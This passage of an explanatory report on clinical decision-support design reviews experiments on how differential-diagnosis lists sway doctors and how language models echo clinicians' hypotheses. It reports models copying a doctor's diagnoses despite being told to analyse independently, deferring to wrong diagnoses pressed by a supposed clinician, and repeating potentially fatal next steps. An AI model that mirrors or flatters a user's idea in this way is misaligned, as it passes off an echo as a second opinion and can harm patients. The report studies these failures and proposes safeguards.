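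Late support makes more sense when all the evidence is available from the start, as with an X-ray, or when the program gives only one answer. It also makes sense when someone must be able to show that a person judged the case independently. Late support probably has to include reasons, or people will keep what they first wrote.

A compromise is to have the doctor write down a first hypothesis after hearing the complaint, then show the list before the doctor asks anything else. The early group in the Isabel trial did almost this. They wrote five or six diagnoses from a single line about the patient, then readily added more than two from the program, though writing down several hypotheses may commit people less than writing down one. This compromise records only the doctor's first impression, but it doesn't delay the suggestions until the end.

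A hospital could test whether each choice is wrong. Early support is the wrong choice if doctors do worse than unaided doctors when the list lacks the right disease, because the list is then narrowing their search. The British trial couldn't test this because its lists always contained the right disease. Late support is the wrong choice if doctors whose first diagnosis was wrong switch to the program's correct suggestion in only a few percent of cases, because they are then using the aid as a formality. The compromise fails if doctors who write down a first hypothesis take up fewer good suggestions than doctors who go straight to the list.

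## What to put in the list and how to present it

The designer of a list of diagnoses has to decide how many diseases to name, what order to put them in, whether to give reasons, and whether to include the diagnosis the doctor already has in mind. Few researchers have varied these features one at a time, so much of the evidence is indirect. Some of the most useful evidence comes from experiments on how people judge the probabilities of options that someone else has written.

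### Naming a disease makes it seem more likely

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 junior doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old actress with twelve hours of pain in her lower right abdomen. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb) and "none of the above". The others saw the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told everyone that the patient had only one condition, so the probabilities should add up to 100%.

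On the short list, "none of the above" covers appendicitis and the other two extra diseases. It should therefore get the same probability as those three diseases and "none of the above" get together on the long list. The averages were quite different:

short list: none of the above = 50%

long list: appendicitis + kidney infection + pelvic inflammatory disease + none of the above = 69%

Most of the extra 19 points came from gastroenteritis, which fell from 31% to 16%.

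Redelmeier and colleagues explain this with support theory, which holds that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event it describes. A category generally seems more probable when someone spells out what it contains, which they call the unpacking principle. Naming diseases may remind doctors of ones they had overlooked, or may just draw attention to ones they had already considered.

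Drawing attention to a possibility can be enough to make people judge it more likely. In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a retired farmer who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of only one outcome: that he would die in the hospital, leave it but die within a year, live one to ten years, or live longer than that. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Physicians already know that a patient might live for more than ten years, so the question gave them no new information. When medical students judged either survival or death in the hospital, the only two possibilities, the averages added up to 99%, which suggests that people don't simply exaggerate whatever a researcher asks about.

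These results are a good argument for naming alternatives. A doctor choosing between "recurrent prostate cancer" and "something else" will probably give the lawyer's cancer too much weight, and seeing "cirrhosis" on the screen should reduce that weight. But the Stanford doctors were judging options the researchers had printed, not diagnoses they had made themselves. The experiment also had no correct answer for the actress's case, so it shows that the long list lowered the probability doctors gave to gastroenteritis, but not that it made them more accurate.

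### A list can look more complete than it is

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment about cars that won't start, which they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that branches into the possible causes of a failure. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

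Other students saw a tree with three of the main branches missing. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have grown by their full share. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Participants and missing branches | "All other problems", full tree | "All other problems", shortened tree | What it should have been |
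|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition and mischief missing | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine missing | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition and mischief missing | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The missing causes accounted for 39 points in the first row, but the students added only about 6 points to "all other problems" and gave the rest to the branches they could see.

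Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same shortened tree, though there were only 29 mechanics. *Ease of recall vs recalled evidence in judgment experts vs laymen* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by omissions but still didn't fully adjust for them. We expect an experienced doctor to notice a gap in a list more often than a student would, but not reliably.

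The fault tree and the actress's case both show that people give more weight to possibilities that are named. Naming cirrhosis lowers the probability the doctor gives to a favorite diagnosis, which is useful if the favorite is wrong, but it also lowers the probability given to every unnamed disease. A list that includes the right disease can shift the doctor's attention from a wrong favorite to the right answer, but a list that omits it may make the doctor more open-minded about four wrong diseases and less likely to think of the right one.

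"None of these" is worth including at the end of the list, but people in both experiments already had such a line and gave it too little weight. Asking users to fill it with many ideas of their own might make things worse. *Ease of recall vs recalled evidence in judgment experts vs laymen* reports that people who generated more reasons for a failure assigned less to "all other problems" than people who generated fewer. The difficulty of listing more reasons seems to have misled them, as it did the students who tried to think of ten different outcomes for a war.

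### The doctor's own diagnosis on the list

If the doctor has already written "recurrent prostate cancer", a program can include that diagnosis among its suggestions or leave it out. Kourtidis and colleagues (2022) came upon this question while investigating why early lists had improved accuracy in the British trials. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, they report three online experiments with family doctors in England. They expected a list to make doctors less certain of their first idea, so that they would look for more information and change their minds more often.

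In the first experiment, 194 doctors each read two short cases, one about chest pain and one about breathlessness. They gave a diagnosis for each and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. For one of the two cases, they then saw an alphabetical list of 18 or 23 diagnoses, which stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds. They then read further findings that fitted the likely diagnosis but could also suggest others. Certainty in the first diagnosis fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it, and doctors changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without. Neither difference was significant. Some doctors complained that the list was long, distracting and confusing.

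In the second experiment, the researchers cut the list to 12 diagnoses and wrote cases that pointed more strongly to one disease. They let 248 doctors request up to seven more findings, designed to favor no diagnosis. The doctors rated how much each finding supported their first diagnosis. They requested about four findings whether or not they had seen a list. With the list, they rated the findings as slightly more supportive of their first diagnosis (5.8 out of 10, against 5.5 without the list), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

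The researchers thought doctors might be looking for their own diagnosis on the list and taking its presence as confirmation. So they ran a third experiment with new doctors and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. To make the comparison fair, they counted only responses in which the doctor's first diagnosis was the most likely one.

| What the doctor saw after giving a diagnosis | Responses | Doctor changed the diagnosis |
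|---|---|---|
| No list | 200 | 18.0% |
| A list that included the most likely diagnosis | 191 | 9.4% |
| A list without it | 190 | 18.9% |

Doctors had about twice the odds of changing their diagnosis when the list left it out than when the list included it, a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.0). But they changed it no more often than doctors who saw no list. If the effect is real, leaving out the doctor's diagnosis avoids a harm but doesn't bring a benefit.

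This result calls for caution. The 9.4% and 18.9% come from separately recruited samples, so the doctors may have differed, and the percentages represent about 18 and 36 changed diagnoses. The new doctors also saw only one case, while the earlier ones had already worked through a case without a list. The researchers changed the instructions too, asking the new doctors to "also consider" the listed diseases, and that wording could have encouraged some changes by itself.

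Changing a diagnosis doesn't necessarily improve it. The extra findings were meant to be neutral, so it was sensible for a doctor to keep the most likely diagnosis. We can't tell from these figures whether the list that included that diagnosis made doctors stubborn or just reassured them about a reasonable answer.

The experiments also contradict the British trials less than they seem to. Every doctor in the experiments had to state a diagnosis and a level of certainty before seeing the list, whereas the GPs who benefited from early support saw it before committing to a diagnosis. The doctors' certainty was also only moderate, at around 6 out of 10, so there was little overconfidence to correct. In all three experiments, doctors who were surer at the start changed their diagnosis less often, and they also asked for less information where the researchers measured this. A list may therefore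 have the least effect on overconfident doctors, even though they need it most.

If the program deletes the doctor's diagnosis from the list, the doctor may conclude that it has been ruled out. It seems better to show the diagnosis on a separate line, labeled as the doctor's own, so that nobody mistakes it for an independent suggestion. Kourtidis and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

### A ranked list against a single argument

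*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of formats, and its results are the least encouraging for lists. The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, for a total of 2,020 assessments. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a menu.

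One group saw a single answer with little or no explanation. Another saw five diagnoses ranked by likelihood, each with a short reason. A third saw one answer with step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought).

| Advice | Radiologists | Gain over no advice, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Cases in which the model's main answer was right | Radiologists who gave the model's answer when it was wrong |
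|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 24 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 15 of 20 | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 30 | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 13 of 20 | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 16 of 20 | 30% |

The last column contains ranges because the researchers separated wrong answers with sound explanations from wrong answers with faulty ones.

Only step-by-step reasoning significantly improved accuracy. The list had little effect on accuracy, and when the model's top answer was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that answer far more often. This counts against the idea that showing several options keeps people from deferring to one. The list included the right diagnosis in 16 cases, always in first or second place. In three of the seven cases where the top item was wrong, the right diagnosis was second.

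Spitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets radiologists check the model, while a list of five makes them feel they have seen all the possibilities. They cite the fault-tree experiment as evidence. This is plausible, but their figures support only part of it. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning followed wrong answers about as often as those who saw a bare answer, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch mistakes. Those who read the reasoning did accept right answers somewhat more often (91% to 94%, compared with 81% to 90%).

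The model's accuracy is a bigger problem. Asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its answers. One patient, a 59-year-old woman with a mass in a long-blind eye and tumors in her liver and bones, had melanoma of the eye. The bare answer mentioned melanoma as a possible source and the step-by-step version gave it as the diagnosis, but the ranked list started with "metastatic carcinoma" and didn't include melanoma. A radiologist who did worse with that list had also been given worse advice, so the format alone may not explain the result.

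Step-by-step reasoning gave the right main answer in three more of the 20 cases than the list did. That is a gap of 15 percentage points, larger than the 9.7-point difference between the two groups of radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still did better when they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But its advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists got 96% of these cases right with the list, 94% with the reasoning, 90% with the bare answer and 78% without advice. These scores are so high that the model must have been right in most of these cases, so we can't learn much from them about how people handle a wrong list.

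The figures for following wrong advice rest on only seven cases for the list, five for the bare answer and four for step-by-step reasoning. The cases also differed between the three formats, which matters because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Radiologists who gave the same wrong answer as the model may have reached it on their own.

The experiment shows that putting four more diagnoses under a favorite, with a sentence about each, doesn't guarantee that anyone considers them, though it doesn't show that lists don't work. The list it tested was also a recommending aid, since the reasons it gave favored the top item. In the melanoma case, that item came with the words "best fit", and the text on each of the others explained why it was less likely.

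### Right suggestions rejected and wrong ones accepted

When people give the same wrong answer as an AI, the match is easier to interpret if another group never saw the AI's answer. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) included such a group. In the study, 22 doctors at a Japanese university hospital read 16 histories that an AI system had compiled from real patients' answers to its questions. The doctors had two minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses, and half of them also saw the system's list of ten suggested diagnoses. The researchers had chosen eight cases in which the list contained the right diagnosis and eight in which it didn't.

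The doctors included the right diagnosis in 57.4% of cases with the list and 56.3% without it. This small difference may combine two opposite effects. In cases where the list contained the right disease, accuracy was 84% with the list and about 73% without it. In cases where the list lacked the right disease, accuracy was 31% with the list and 39% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant in such a small trial, but both are in the direction we would expect from the fault-tree experiment.

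Doctors left out the correct diagnosis in 14 of the 88 answers (15.9%) where the list included it. Doctors who never saw the list missed the same diagnoses more often, in about 27% of answers. In 26 of all 176 answers written with the list (14.8%), doctors gave only wrong diagnoses from it. Interns did this in 25% of their answers, residents in 12.5% and senior doctors in 9.4%.

In a second paper on the same trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) counted how many of the doctors' diagnoses also appeared on the AI's list. The share was 70.2% among doctors who saw the list and 55.1% among those who didn't. The list therefore accounts for about 15 points of the overlap, and the rest would have occurred anyway. A researcher who counted every match as deference would overstate the list's influence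 several times over.

The list influenced the doctors' second and third choices more than their first. It raised the overlap between their diagnoses and the list by 10 points for the diagnosis they thought most likely and by 18 or 19 points for the other two. A designer would want roughly this pattern, in which doctors keep their favorite and use the list to fill in alternatives. But they had space for only three diagnoses, so a wrong suggestion could push out a better idea of their own. In the cases where the list was wrong, 56% of the diagnoses written by doctors who had seen it were on the list, again about 15 points more than without it.

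Most residents and senior doctors said they thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns checked it soon after reading the case. The interns' higher rate of wrong answers could come from this habit, from knowing less, or both. Some participants said they sensed a list was wrong but had only intuition to go on. Harada and colleagues suggest showing which findings led to each suggestion, so that a doctor could discount a disease the program proposed only because of vague symptoms.

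### How long the list should be

None of these experiments varied only the length of the list. Spitzer's radiologists gained nothing from the third, fourth and fifth suggestions, because the right diagnosis was never among them. On McDuff's much harder cases, only about half of the right diagnoses in the model's top ten were in first place, so a list of two would probably have left out many of them. A sensible length depends on how difficult the cases are and how well the model ranks its answers.

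Even a list of ten may omit the right diagnosis. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* examined a system like the one Harada's team used, but in ordinary practice, and reports that the right diagnosis appeared on only half of the system's ten-item lists. The even split in Harada's trial between lists with and without the right diagnosis was therefore less artificial than it looks.

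Spitzer and colleagues argue that a longer list makes people less likely to think of anything else. They may be right, but in the fault-tree experiment, the shorter trees misled people because they left out common causes. Cutting a list from ten diseases to four reduces the reading but makes it more likely that the right disease is missing.

Longer lists can also lead to more tests. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students a case about a journalist with lupus, a fever and a headache. They told half of the students that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". For the other half, they also named four more serious conditions, such as an infection or bleeding inside the skull. The share of students who recommended a CT scan of the head rose from 20% to 32%. Some of the extra scans may have been justified, since the patient was taking steroids, but the students who read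 the longer list had no more information about her than the others.

### Redesigning one list for the lawyer

Suppose the doctor has examined the lawyer with abdominal pain, read the blood tests and written "recurrent prostate cancer". An imaginary program responds with this list:

1. Recurrent prostate cancer, 55%
2. Stomach cancer, 15%
3. Peptic ulcer, 10%
4. Liver cirrhosis, 8%
5. Gallstones, 5%
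6. Pancreatitis, 4%
7. Depression, 3%

The right disease is fourth on the list, so a test of the program would count the list as a success. But the doctor sees their own diagnosis first, with a high number beside it, and has little reason to read that far.

A better version would start with a separate line: "Your diagnosis: recurrent prostate cancer. It could explain the irregular liver, if the cancer has spread there. It does not explain the spider nevi or the shrunken testicles." The program would list its alternatives below that, in alphabetical order.

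| Also consider | Findings that fit | Findings that fit poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic hepatitis | Heavy drinking, high liver enzymes and bilirubin, spider nevi | Shrunken testicles |
| Liver cirrhosis | Heavy drinking, irregular liver, spider nevi, swollen abdomen and ankles, shrunken testicles | Pain in the upper abdomen has many likelier causes |
| Peptic ulcer | Pain in the upper abdomen, earlier ulcer, smoking | Irregular liver, spider nevi |
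| Stomach cancer | Pain in the upper abdomen, smoking, irregular liver if the cancer has spread | Spider nevi, shrunken testicles |
| A disease not listed here | The right disease is missing from about half of this program's lists | |

The doctor's diagnosis is now outside the list because doctors may treat its appearance among the suggestions as confirmation. The evidence for this is fairly weak and comes mainly from Kourtidis's comparison of two separate samples. The diagnosis should stay visible because it could still be right. *Liver metastases*, a case report, describes cancer that had spread to the liver and raised the pressure in the vein supplying that organ. This complication is typical of cirrhosis and rarely caused by cancer, but because cancer can cause it, the lawyer's swollen abdomen doesn't rule cancer out.

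Removing the ranking and the percentages should make it harder to accept the top item without reading the others. Spitzer's radiologists often gave a wrong top answer, and the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's experiment reacted strongly to a mark that appeared at an arbitrary threshold. Both results are suggestive, but neither team compared a ranked list with the same list unranked. Removing the ranking also discards the information in the order. If a hospital finds that its program's first two suggestions are nearly always enough, it should probably keep the ranking and accept some deference.

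The case for adding reasons is stronger for a single answer than for a list. Spitzer's list already had a short reason for each disease and still helped very little. This table also has a column for what fits poorly with each disease, including the one the program would have put first, so a doctor can find the weak point in any of them. None of these experiments tested that layout. The table still favors cirrhosis, which has the most findings in its row, but the doctor can check each of those findings against the patient, which they can't do with a figure like "8%".

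The shorter list drops gallstones, pancreatitis and depression because they explain neither the irregular liver nor the spider nevi, and each extra diagnosis may prompt a test. An ulcer doesn't explain those findings either, but it stays because the lawyer has had one before and it could be a second problem. The list adds alcoholic hepatitis because it fits several findings that the original list attributed only to cirrhosis. The experiments give only weak support for any particular length, so the program should let the doctor open the longer list.

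The last line is included because people pay too little attention to what a list omits. Slovic and colleagues found this in students and again in mechanics, and Redelmeier and colleagues found something very similar in doctors, so the evidence for this problem is the best of all. But all of those people had a line for other possibilities and underused it, so the evidence that adding one helps is poor. Stating how often the program's lists lack the right disease might work better than the bare words "none of these", provided the hospital has measured the figure on its own patients. The "half" in the table comes from the Japanese system.

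## Keeping the machine's suggestions independent of the user's first idea

Suppose a doctor types the lawyer's findings into a program, adds "I think his prostate cancer is back", and asks what else it could be. If the program's list includes recurrent prostate cancer, the doctor may mistake a repetition of their own idea for a second opinion.

A program's agreement with a doctor is evidence only if the program could have disagreed. Bayes' rule shows why. Using invented numbers, suppose a program that sees only the findings lists recurrent cancer for 80% of patients who have it and 20% of similar patients who don't. If the doctor has also diagnosed recurrent cancer, the program's agreement should multiply the doctor's odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. But if the program has seen the doctor's diagnosis and lists it 95% of the time whether or not the patient has it, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so its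 agreement shouldn't change the odds. A doctor who doesn't know the program saw the diagnosis will still multiply the odds by 4 and end up too confident.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes the same argument about chatbots in general. If a chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, even an unbiased user who takes them for a fair sample becomes overconfident. Teaching doctors to be open-minded would therefore not solve the problem.

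Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, use the term "content steering" for the shift in a model's later output towards hypotheses the user has already given it. Agreement that would have occurred anyway doesn't count. Content steering differs from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Users can notice when a reply praises their idea, but a steered list contains no praise and may even be labelled "independent analysis", so they can't tell where its items came from.

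### The copied list in the GPT-4 trial

In Everett's trial, the model had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it wasn't doing so.

Everett and colleagues therefore compared 58 of the model's analyses with the three diagnoses that doctors had written on their own. The model had seen a doctor's answers before writing half of these analyses. Its list of five diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had seen only the patient's case. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

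This check was unplanned and covered only two of the trial's six patients. The diagnosis percentages represent 14 cases and one case out of 29. Even so, the gap is much too wide to be due to chance, and it appeared despite an explicit instruction to prevent it.

### Sixty-one hospital cases

Lopez and colleagues measured the effect on 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-80B and LLaMA 3.3 70B. Most of these models can be set to reason more or less before answering, which made 21 configurations.

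Each configuration listed diagnoses and next steps 20 times per case under each of three conditions. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's reasoning, taken from the published discussion, which included the right diagnosis. In the third, it instead received a misleading version of that reasoning. The researchers had deleted the right diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. They instructed the model not to mimic the clinician.

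| Overlap with the expert | Model saw only the case | Model also saw the expert's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more diagnoses in common | 65.8% | 93.5% |
| No diagnoses in common | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Three or more next steps in common | 20.3% | 53.8% |

The first column shows how often the model and the expert agreed without any contact, so content steering accounts only for the difference between the columns, not the whole 93.5%. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the answers real doctors had written in Everett's trial. In that test, the share of lists with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

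The models included the right diagnosis more often when given the expert's reasoning, by 20.4 percentage points on average, and less often when given the misleading reasoning, by 5.4 points. The increase was significant in all 21 configurations and the decrease in 14.

### How much of the gain is echo

The expert's list contained the right diagnosis, so a model that copied the whole list without reading the case would have included it every time. The 20.4 points therefore mix better reasoning with copying, and Lopez and colleagues say they can't separate the two.

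Another of their experiments gives some evidence on this. After each model chose a final diagnosis, the simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it was right. A model that weighed the arguments well would often change its diagnosis in the first case and seldom in the second.

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis when wrong | Switched to the wrong diagnosis when right |
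|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o deferred almost every time, so its improvement with the expert's list probably came mostly from copying. GPT-5 with reasoning was much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct.

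For an aid that is meant to widen a doctor's thinking, the 20.4 points hardly matter anyway. A doctor who already has the right diagnosis doesn't need to read it again. What counts is whether at least one of the two has it:

right diagnosis on either list = share of cases in which the doctor has it + share in which the doctor lacks it × how often the machine lists it in those cases

Content steering can improve the machine's list when the doctor is right, but that adds nothing to this total. It lowers the last term, the machine's chance of supplying a diagnosis the doctor missed, which is the whole reason for having the aid. The misleading condition measures this loss because its clinician never has the right diagnosis. GPT-5 without reasoning listed the right diagnosis in 75.5% of runs when it saw only the case and in 65.1% after the misleading list, so it lost about one in seven of the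 correct diagnoses it would have added. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell.

The loss may be larger than the 5.4-point average when a doctor is firmly committed to one wrong idea. The misleading list left out the right disease but didn't emphasize any particular wrong one. Some of the published cases may also have been in the models' training data, which would have made the models harder to steer away from the right diagnosis.

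### Who the idea comes from

In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,035 cases in stages and asked for a diagnosis. They then told the model that other people favored a specific wrong diagnosis, and asked it to reconsider. They described these people as experienced clinicians in one version and as neighbors with no medical training in the other.

Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' opinion than after the neighbors', by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. The gap was especially large in the four models built for medicine, two versions each of MedGemma and Med42. The other three were GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The two messages also differed in other wording, so the researchers ran a check with GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source. Its accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbors. These models therefore gave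 way more to doctors, the people likely to use them in a hospital, than to neighbors, though most of the seven are small and a hospital's main model might resist better.

A model can still add new ideas after seeing the user's view. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study from African primary care, reviewers found new diagnostic insights in 94% of a model's responses to clinicians' work. In one case, the clinician had diagnosed a young woman with only a runny nose, and the model identified signs of anemia in her blood count. But the 94% figure comes without a comparison to responses written without the clinician's diagnosis, so it can't show how much the model left out after seeing it.

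### Remedies that leave the user's idea in view

Of the remedies Lopez and colleagues tested, the most consistent was telling the model that the clinician is unsure. They put a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's list and tested it with GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With the statement, the models recovered the correct diagnoses they had lost because of the misleading list. For instance, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the correct diagnosis had fallen from 70.5% to 67.3%, and the statement raised it to 73.0%. The models also kept the improvement they got from the expert's list. A system instruction describing the user as an inexperienced clinician worked about as well in some models.

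Both remedies also reduced the copying of harmful next steps. Across the three models, the share of moderately harmful steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs fell from 24.2% to about 1%. The remedies were less effective against potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these at least once in 20 runs without a remedy, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one.

A designer who uses this remedy should have the program add the statement of uncertainty automatically. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too early feels sure, so they wouldn't tick a box marked "I am uncertain" in the cases where it would help most. But an automatic "I am uncertain" would often misstate what the doctor thinks, so "this list may be incomplete" would be more honest. Lopez and colleagues didn't compare wordings that closely.

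More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5's loss from the misleading list shrank from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which lost little to begin with, showed no such pattern.

The researchers also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept 73.1% of the helpful ones. It would be a poor filter for hypotheses, though, because a disease that appears in three runs out of 20 may be the one the doctor hasn't thought of.

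### Models that close early on their own

It is simpler not to tell the model the doctor's idea. That protects the list from the doctor's premature closure, but the model may also narrow the list too early.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) use "premature closure" more broadly than most researchers, for any answer that the available information doesn't support. They took multiple-choice questions from two sets of medical exams and removed the correct option from half the questions. The instructions let the models decline to answer if no option was appropriate. The table shows how often the models still chose a wrong option on MedQA, a set of American exam questions.

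| Model | Ordinary instructions | With a warning to abstain unless highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

On AfriMed-QA, a set of questions from African medical schools, the rates under ordinary instructions ranged from 53% to 82%. The warning helped every model and lowered most models' accuracy on the intact questions by only about one point, though Grok 3's accuracy fell more.

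An exam question strongly encourages an answer, so these rates don't predict how often a model would be wrong in a clinic. But they are a reason not to give a model the doctor's three diagnoses and ask which fits best. If all three are wrong, the model will probably choose one anyway.

Handler and colleagues found something similar in open conversation. When a patient's question lacked necessary details but showed no sign of danger, the five models answered without asking for more information in 73% to 96% of cases.

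The most widely reported result on models' differential diagnoses comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 21 models step by step on 29 written cases. The models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok families, and the newest included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. All did worst on the differential diagnosis, where failure rates often exceeded 80%, and best on the final diagnosis. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reported that the models failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

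That result sounds worse than it is, because the questions asked the model to select every condition that applied, and an answer failed if it missed one or added one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will fail about 80% of such questions (1 − 0.85¹⁰). A list with one disease too many could still be very useful to a doctor. Rao and colleagues also left the optional reasoning settings off. They tested no clinicians, so their results don't show that doctors would do better.

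In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested models that had to request the evidence themselves. They gave 32 models 20 complex blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds, and scored them on diagnosis, weighing alternatives and treatment. The models included recent versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, at 68.1%, and LLaMA 3.3 70B the lowest, at 40.2%. Every model scored lowest on weighing alternatives, where the average score was 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for diagnosis.

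The models also gathered less information in the last round, obtaining 57% of what was available in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. When the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, the final one was still not fully right in 65.6% of cases. Braitsch and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, but half of the diagnoses that were right at first also lost credit by the end. Stricter marking must explain part of both figures, because the later rounds required an exact subtype of the disease. Some models recovered well. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, corrected seven of its eight early errors.

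Models sometimes miss answers they could have worked out because they stop gathering evidence too early. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models chose among ten possible diagnoses and decided for themselves when they had enough evidence. When researchers supplied the missing evidence in cases where a model had stopped too soon and been wrong, the model ranked the right diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of them. Telling models to wait has a drawback, however. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test with psychiatric cases, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and several others often committed too early, while the more cautious models also held back when the evidence was sufficient.

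Newer models still have this problem. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models (GPT-5.6, Gemma 4 and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1, Gemini 3.8, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8) on artificial patients with one to four conditions at once. When the models had to interview the patient, none found the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of cases. This is another strict measure, since one extra diagnosis makes the answer wrong. More tellingly, when patients had two equally severe conditions, GPT-5.6 found the one whose symptoms were mentioned at the start of the conversation about twice as often as the other. Making it ask more questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

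This matters to designers because the doctor often chooses which findings come first. A summary that starts with the lawyer's prostate cancer can steer the model even if it doesn't propose a diagnosis.

### Asking the model first

Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's list before entering the doctor's reasoning, at least with models that are easily swayed by the user's view. The doctor can still see the list later. A program can query the model as soon as the findings are on file and hide the result until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. This keeps the advantages of late support and prevents the model from copying the doctor's ideas, as happened in Everett's trial.

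| Step | In the lawyer's case | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Take the findings from the record, without anyone's diagnosis | Include the spider nevi and the blood tests; leave out a note such as "recurrence?" | Summaries by doctors with different first ideas produce different lists |
| Query the model in a new conversation | Ask which diseases could explain the findings, and which findings each leaves unexplained | The list resembles this doctor's ideas more than those of other doctors who saw the same case |
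| Store the list and the time | Cirrhosis, alcoholic hepatitis, stomach cancer, recurrent prostate cancer | The list on the screen differs from the stored one, or the doctor's entry is older than the list |
| Compare it with the doctor's list | Recurrent prostate cancer is on both | A clinician who checks a sample disagrees with the matches |
| Remove duplicates and show the rest | Cirrhosis, alcoholic hepatitis and stomach cancer, with the doctor's own diagnosis on a separate line | Hardly anything is left, or what is left seldom includes the right disease when the doctor has missed it |

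The check in the second row is essentially the one Everett and colleagues used. Two people who read the same case will agree on some diagnoses, so high overlap doesn't prove that the doctor's view leaked to the model. But if it didn't leak, the model's diagnoses should match that doctor's no more often than they match those of a colleague of similar skill.

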